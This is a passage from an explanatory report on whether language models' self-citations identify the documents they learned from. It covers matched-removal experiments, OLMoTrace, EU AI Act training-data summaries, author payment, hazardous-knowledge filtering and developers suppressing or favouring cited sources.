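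Redundancy can hide a real difference. If either document is enough to teach the fact, the matched difference will be near zero for any model, so the test also removes both documents. If accuracy is about 90% when either document is removed alone but 10% when both are removed, each document was enough, and the experimenter should use fewer copies. If accuracy stays high without both, the model already knew the facts or could guess them. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports the same problem with passages in a prompt, where a model's prior knowledge invisibly affects removal scores.

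Training a model to cite can change its answers. In *Strangers to Themselves*, training models on records of their own behaviour made them better at predicting that behaviour but also changed it. Every retrained model should therefore go through the same citation training as the original before answering the questions.

If retraining takes too much compute, an experimenter might use influence scores instead, but a document can score highly because of the same surface features that lead a model to cite it. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with decoy documents that copied the question's wording, the standard gradient-based scores ranked a true document above a decoy for the same question at most half the time.

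Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that influence scores computed on untrained networks were still informative on several tasks. An untrained network has learned nothing, so those scores can reflect only the data and the network's design. If cited documents score higher than matched ones, the experimenter should therefore repeat the calculation on the model from before it trained on the documents, because a gap that already exists there can't come from what the model learned from them.

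### Results that would support each hypothesis

The origin hypothesis predicts a matched difference well above zero across many seeds. It also predicts that the model will cite B much more often when it learned the fact from B than when it learned it from A. The label hypothesis predicts that the model will cite B at about the same rate in both groups. It also predicts that the model won't cite the document with extra unlabeled copies more often, even when removing that document causes a larger drop in correct answers.

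The two tests could also disagree. A large matched difference with no gap in the label-swap test would suggest that documents that teach facts well also teach their labels well. The label hypothesis would then be right about how the model chooses a citation, but the citations would still help a developer find influential documents in that corpus, unless the developer attached the labels in a later round of training. A matched difference near zero with a clear label-swap gap would suggest that the model can detect whether a labeled document taught it a fact, but not which of two labeled documents contributed more.

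Either result would apply most directly to the model and training method in the experiment. The facts would also be simpler than most, because each would have two sources instead of hundreds.

The matched-removal test needs 40 runs of continual pretraining, five for each of eight seeds. This is practical for a small open model, but outsiders can't run the test on a closed commercial model because they can't retrain it or restart it from an earlier checkpoint. Influence scores don't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues computed them on a substitute model, which worked reasonably well when the substitute shared the target's general architecture. The method failed when they didn't know the architecture, even though they had all the training data and could query the target.

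## Uses in transparency, data audits and tracing hazardous knowledge

Most people who rely on a self-citation will never retrain a model, and some don't need to, depending on how they use the citation.

| Use | What the user needs to know | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a claim | A real document supports it | Read the document |
| Auditing training data | A particular document was in the data, and sometimes that it affected the model | Search the data, then retrain without the document or estimate its influence |
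| Paying authors | How much each document contributed | Measure the effect of many combinations of documents |
| Removing hazardous knowledge | Which sets of documents would be enough to teach it | Remove them, retrain and test the model |

### Checking a claim

Someone who wants to check that the Ellerholt Bridge opened in 1911 needs a real document that gives the year. "Valley Crossings" is enough, even if the model learned almost nothing from it. Self-citation can serve this purpose as long as the reader opens the document.

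A reader who opens a wrong citation loses a few minutes. The greater risk is that the reader sees a plausible title and doesn't look further. Even after active indexing, more than two thirds of the citations from Huang and colleagues' model were wrong, so an unopened citation adds little support to a claim. A chatbot with web search is usually better for finding sources, because the search program returns pages that exist.

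### Proving that a document was in the training data

People have various reasons for needing to know whether a particular document was in a model's training data. An author may want to know whether a developer used an article without permission, a company may need to check the licence on some code, and a private person may want to find out whether the model was trained on a page with their address.

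A model's citation of Hollis's article about a bridge doesn't prove that the model was trained on it. A model trained only on forty later articles about the bridge could cite Hollis's article correctly. Reciting a long passage from the article would be stronger evidence, although the model might have learned the passage from a copy on another website. That possibility may not matter to a copyright holder, but it would matter to someone trying to find out which website the developer scraped.

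A developer may have trained a model on a document that the model doesn't cite. The document may have had no title in the training data, or it may be one of 230 that state the same fact, and the model cites only one of them.

An auditor can learn little from whether a model cites an article, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the article was in the training data. When asked about the article's subject, the model cites the article 30% of the time if it was in the data, and 20% of the time if the model knows of it only from bibliographies. A citation then raises the probability that the article was in the data to 60%, and the absence of one lowers it to 47%.

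Some disputes only require showing that a document was in the training data, for example if a licence forbids any use in training. Others depend on whether the model would have produced the same output without the document. Only retraining or a well-tested influence estimate can begin to answer that causal question.

### Matching exact words

An auditor with access to the training data can search it directly. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built for the open OLMo models, does this for 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in the training text, sorted by the text that follows, as a dictionary sorts words. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the part of the index left to search.

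To trace an answer, the tool goes through these steps:

1. Starting from each token in the answer, it looks up the rest of the answer in the index. The whole text is rarely there, but one of the two entries on either side of where it would be must share the longest possible opening with it. A single lookup therefore finds the longest match from that token.
2. It discards matches that lie inside longer ones, run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
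3. For each remaining match, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. It keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. An average answer of 458 tokens keeps 23.
4. It fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the question and answer.

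Each of the 40 steps takes two disk reads in each of the index's 12 parts, so the tool needs 40 × 2 × 12 = 960 reads per token. At 80,000 reads a second, a 100-token answer takes 1.2 seconds.

OLMoTrace searches only the training data, so every document it returns was in that data. This makes it much better than self-citation for proving that a document was included. It can also help users check claims. When an OLMo model generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data, and users can often follow a link to the original web page.

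A document can contain the same words as a model's answer without supporting the answer. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the results for 98 conversations, it judged the top document to be on the right topic in only 63% of them. The search might miss a page that gives a bridge's opening year in other words and return one about a railway station that "opened in 1911". A match also doesn't show that the model learned anything from the document. If hundreds of documents contain the phrase, the ten shown are a random sample, and the model might have written the same words without any of them.

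Small edits are a particular problem with code, because models often rename variables to suit the user's program. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) combined two kinds of search to handle such edits. A small neural network finds the 100 pieces of code most similar to a fragment, and a standard plagiarism detector then ranks them by the short strings of characters they share with the fragment. In a collection of 100,000 pieces, with some names in the fragments replaced at random, the combination did about as well as the detector alone on 30-token fragments and up to 5.4% better on fragments of 60 tokens or more. The fragments came from the collection itself, so the test doesn't show how well the method would trace code written by a language model.

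Gurioli and colleagues left out code with altered statements or rewritten logic because it might be generalised from many sources, with no single correct one to find. They also say that a match doesn't establish that the model memorised the code, and that their method works only if the training data is accessible, which it isn't for most models.

### What EU law requires

Outside auditors usually have to rely on what developers publish. The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including open-source models, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that companies have to fill in. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives these dates:

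| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The requirement applies to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office can enforce it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before August 2025 |

Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, by the privacy association IAPP. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. On 24 August, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

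The form asks for different levels of detail about different kinds of data. For each type of data, such as text or images, a company must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used. For websites it scraped itself, it must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A company that licensed data from rightsholders need only say so and state what type of content the licenses cover. Companies report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

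The summary doesn't have to identify individual works, and the European Commission states that the AI Office won't check whether a company used a particular work. So even a complete summary would rarely settle an audit. If the first page about the Ellerholt Bridge was on a local historian's small website, the domain would probably fall outside the top 10% that the summary lists. Even if the domain were listed, the historian would still not know whether the company had used that page. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

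The required sections also leave out documents that a chatbot retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them. A web citation and a training summary can therefore both be accurate even if they have no documents in common.

### What developers have published

Companies were slow to comply. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It assessed the five documents it did find against 242 checks. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, scored 93% for transparency. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which wasn't labeled as an official summary, scored 33%. In response to one question about the model's data, it stated only that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information.

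More summaries had appeared by the time enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none of the companies had named the specific websites they crawled. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't give the version they used. An auditor who knew the version could look up which pages it contains, though the company might have filtered some out before training.

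A later tally, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. These grades measure how clearly and fully a company filled in the form. The lab can't check whether the answers are true because it has no access to the training data.

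Technical reports sometimes contain more detail, but newer ones don't always contain more than older ones. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, October 2026) is an audit of 41 entries from 17 model families, where an entry is one model or a group documented together. The two researchers scored each entry on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining, taken from an existing transparency index. A language model went through the documents first, and both researchers then checked every score. A newer model got credit for information in an older report only if its developer stated that the information still applied.

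| Type of model | Entries | Average score out of 24 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights available, limited access to data and code | 27 | 5.19 | 1–10 |
| Substantial access to data and code as well | 14 | 16.07 | 14–18 |

The gap results partly from the method, because access to data and code helped determine both the group and the score. Comparisons between successive releases are more informative. The score fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. The total can also stay the same when the criteria met change. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 met three criteria that OLMo 2 hadn't and failed three that OLMo 2 had met.

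For an audit, losing the names of sources may matter most. The report on Meta's first Llama model listed its data sources and how heavily each was sampled. The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 reports have no equivalent list, although the Llama 3.1 report describes the data processing in more detail than the Llama 2 report. All 14 of the more open models met the criterion for replicable training data, but none of the 27 models with limited access did, so outsiders couldn't rebuild those models' data to look for a cited document.

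Ul Islam and Zaman point out that a failed criterion doesn't prove that a company hid or withdrew anything. They also sampled only models with downloadable weights and mostly required a technical report, so their study provides no direct evidence about closed commercial models.

### Paying authors

A developer who wanted to pay authors for contributing to a model's answers might start by counting citations, because that is easy. For the Ellerholt Bridge, this method would give "Valley Crossings" the whole payment and the other three pages nothing, even if all four had contributed equally to the model's knowledge of the year. Dividing the credit properly would require a measure of each page's share, such as Shapley values.

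Payment by citation would also change what publishers write. If models choose labels mainly by subject, a publisher could earn more by giving its pages obvious titles and repeating them after every fact, without contributing anything new. The developer could avoid this by paying a referral fee based on visits to a page, so nobody would have to work out what the model had learned from it.

### Tracing hazardous knowledge

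Developers want to keep some knowledge out of their models, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. If a model shows such knowledge and cites a document for it, retraining without that document may not remove the knowledge, because the model can learn it from other documents. The developer needs to find and delete enough of these documents that the model can't learn it from the rest.

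Suppose that 40 documents contain a piece of hazardous knowledge and that a model can learn it from any one of them. A filter that independently catches each document 95% of the time would miss two on average and have only a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of catching all 40. If the model needs at least three of the documents, the filter can miss two and still work, so its chance of success rises to 68%. The developer therefore needs to know how many documents are enough to teach the knowledge, and a citation doesn't contain that information.

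Filtering training data by topic avoids the need to trace hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models lacked much of the hazardous knowledge but did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted further training on relevant text, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times the resistance of models with safeguards added after training. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information given in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection once a model can search the web.

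Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who later finds that the filter missed something has to retrain the model or try to remove the knowledge from it. Removal often doesn't last. Ghosal and colleagues used ordinary gradient-based training to remove a model's knowledge of the *Harry Potter* books, then restored it in fewer than ten further training steps. Their own model, which is designed so that sources can be removed, resisted the same attack. They also describe methods from 2024 and 2025 that confine what a model learns from chosen sources to a reserved set of weights, which a developer can later delete.

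Like data filtering, these designs require the developer to identify the relevant documents before training. They may also work less well for hazardous knowledge scattered across many sources, because Ghosal and colleagues' model stores widely repeated facts in its shared part.

A self-citation could help a developer find gaps in a training-data filter. If a model trained on filtered data still answers a dangerous question and names a document, the developer can look at what kind of document it is, search for others like it and see why the filter missed them.

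### Naming some sources and withholding others

A developer has a good reason to prevent a public chatbot from citing hazardous documents, because users could use the citations to find them. But a developer could also use the same control to hide sources for worse reasons.

A developer can very easily hide a source in the systems that Khalifa and colleagues and Huang and colleagues built, because the model can cite only labels stored in a prefix tree. If the developer deletes "Valley Crossings" from the tree, the model can no longer cite it, but the weights and the answer stay the same. Without such a tree, a developer could train the model on examples that never cite a certain publisher, or leave titles out of the training text.

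A developer could also train a model to favour a particular source in its citations. If the developer had a licensing agreement with a publisher, it could attach source labels only to that publisher's pages and train the model on them after the model had learned the same facts elsewhere. The model would then cite the publisher for knowledge that came from other people's work. Each citation might still pass a check that the source supports the claim, because the publisher's pages do state the facts.

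Developers may have financial reasons to suppress some self-citations and encourage others. Naming an unlicensed source could help someone suing the company, and naming a partner could strengthen a business relationship. There is no good evidence of how often companies manipulate self-citations. But *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), an opinion piece, argued that large developers were probably using the year before enforcement to disclose as little as possible. If companies withhold information from a legally required form, auditors shouldn't expect to find it in their models' self-citations.

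An auditor with the developer's cooperation can test for such manipulation. The auditor should ask for the list of labels the model is allowed to cite, compare it with the training data, and check whether the missing documents share something, such as a publisher. Running the model with and without the restriction would also help. If the model gives "Valley Crossings" a high probability without the restriction and none with it, the developer has removed a citation that the model had learned.

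### Self-citations as leads

Self-citation is most useful for finding documents worth testing, because it takes little compute. Generating a title takes a few tokens, while OLMoTrace needs an index stored on 40 terabytes of disks. A model trained to cite can also connect a fact to a document that uses quite different words, which a search for exact wording would miss.

Self-citation adds less when the existing search is already good. Word matching found a supporting passage for 84.5% of facts in Chang and colleagues' corpus. If self-citation found the right document for 30% of the rest, it would add about five successes per hundred facts. In *DataDignity*, where the best search program succeeded for only 52% of answers, the same 30% would add about 14 per hundred answers. Both estimates are optimistic, because facts that a search program misses may also be hard for a model to cite.

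An investigator with access to the training data could use self-citations like this:

1. Ask for the source several times, in different wording, and collect every document the model names.
2. Look for each document in the training data. If it isn't there, the model must have learned the citation from other text.
3. Read the document to see whether it supports the claim.
4. Search for other documents that state the same fact, including paraphrases, whether or not the model cites them.
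5. If the question is about cause, remove the whole group, retrain the model and ask again. Then put some of the documents back to find out how many are enough.

A reader who only wants to check a claim needs the third step, and an audit may end at the second. For the hazardous knowledge above, the fourth and fifth steps matter most, and the citation is only a starting point for the search.

An outsider without access to a closed model's training data can still ask the model for its sources and read them. The outsider could also ask the developer whether the model was trained on the cited documents. This is a narrower request than asking for everything the developer used, but the outsider would have to trust the reply or persuade a court or regulator to check it.
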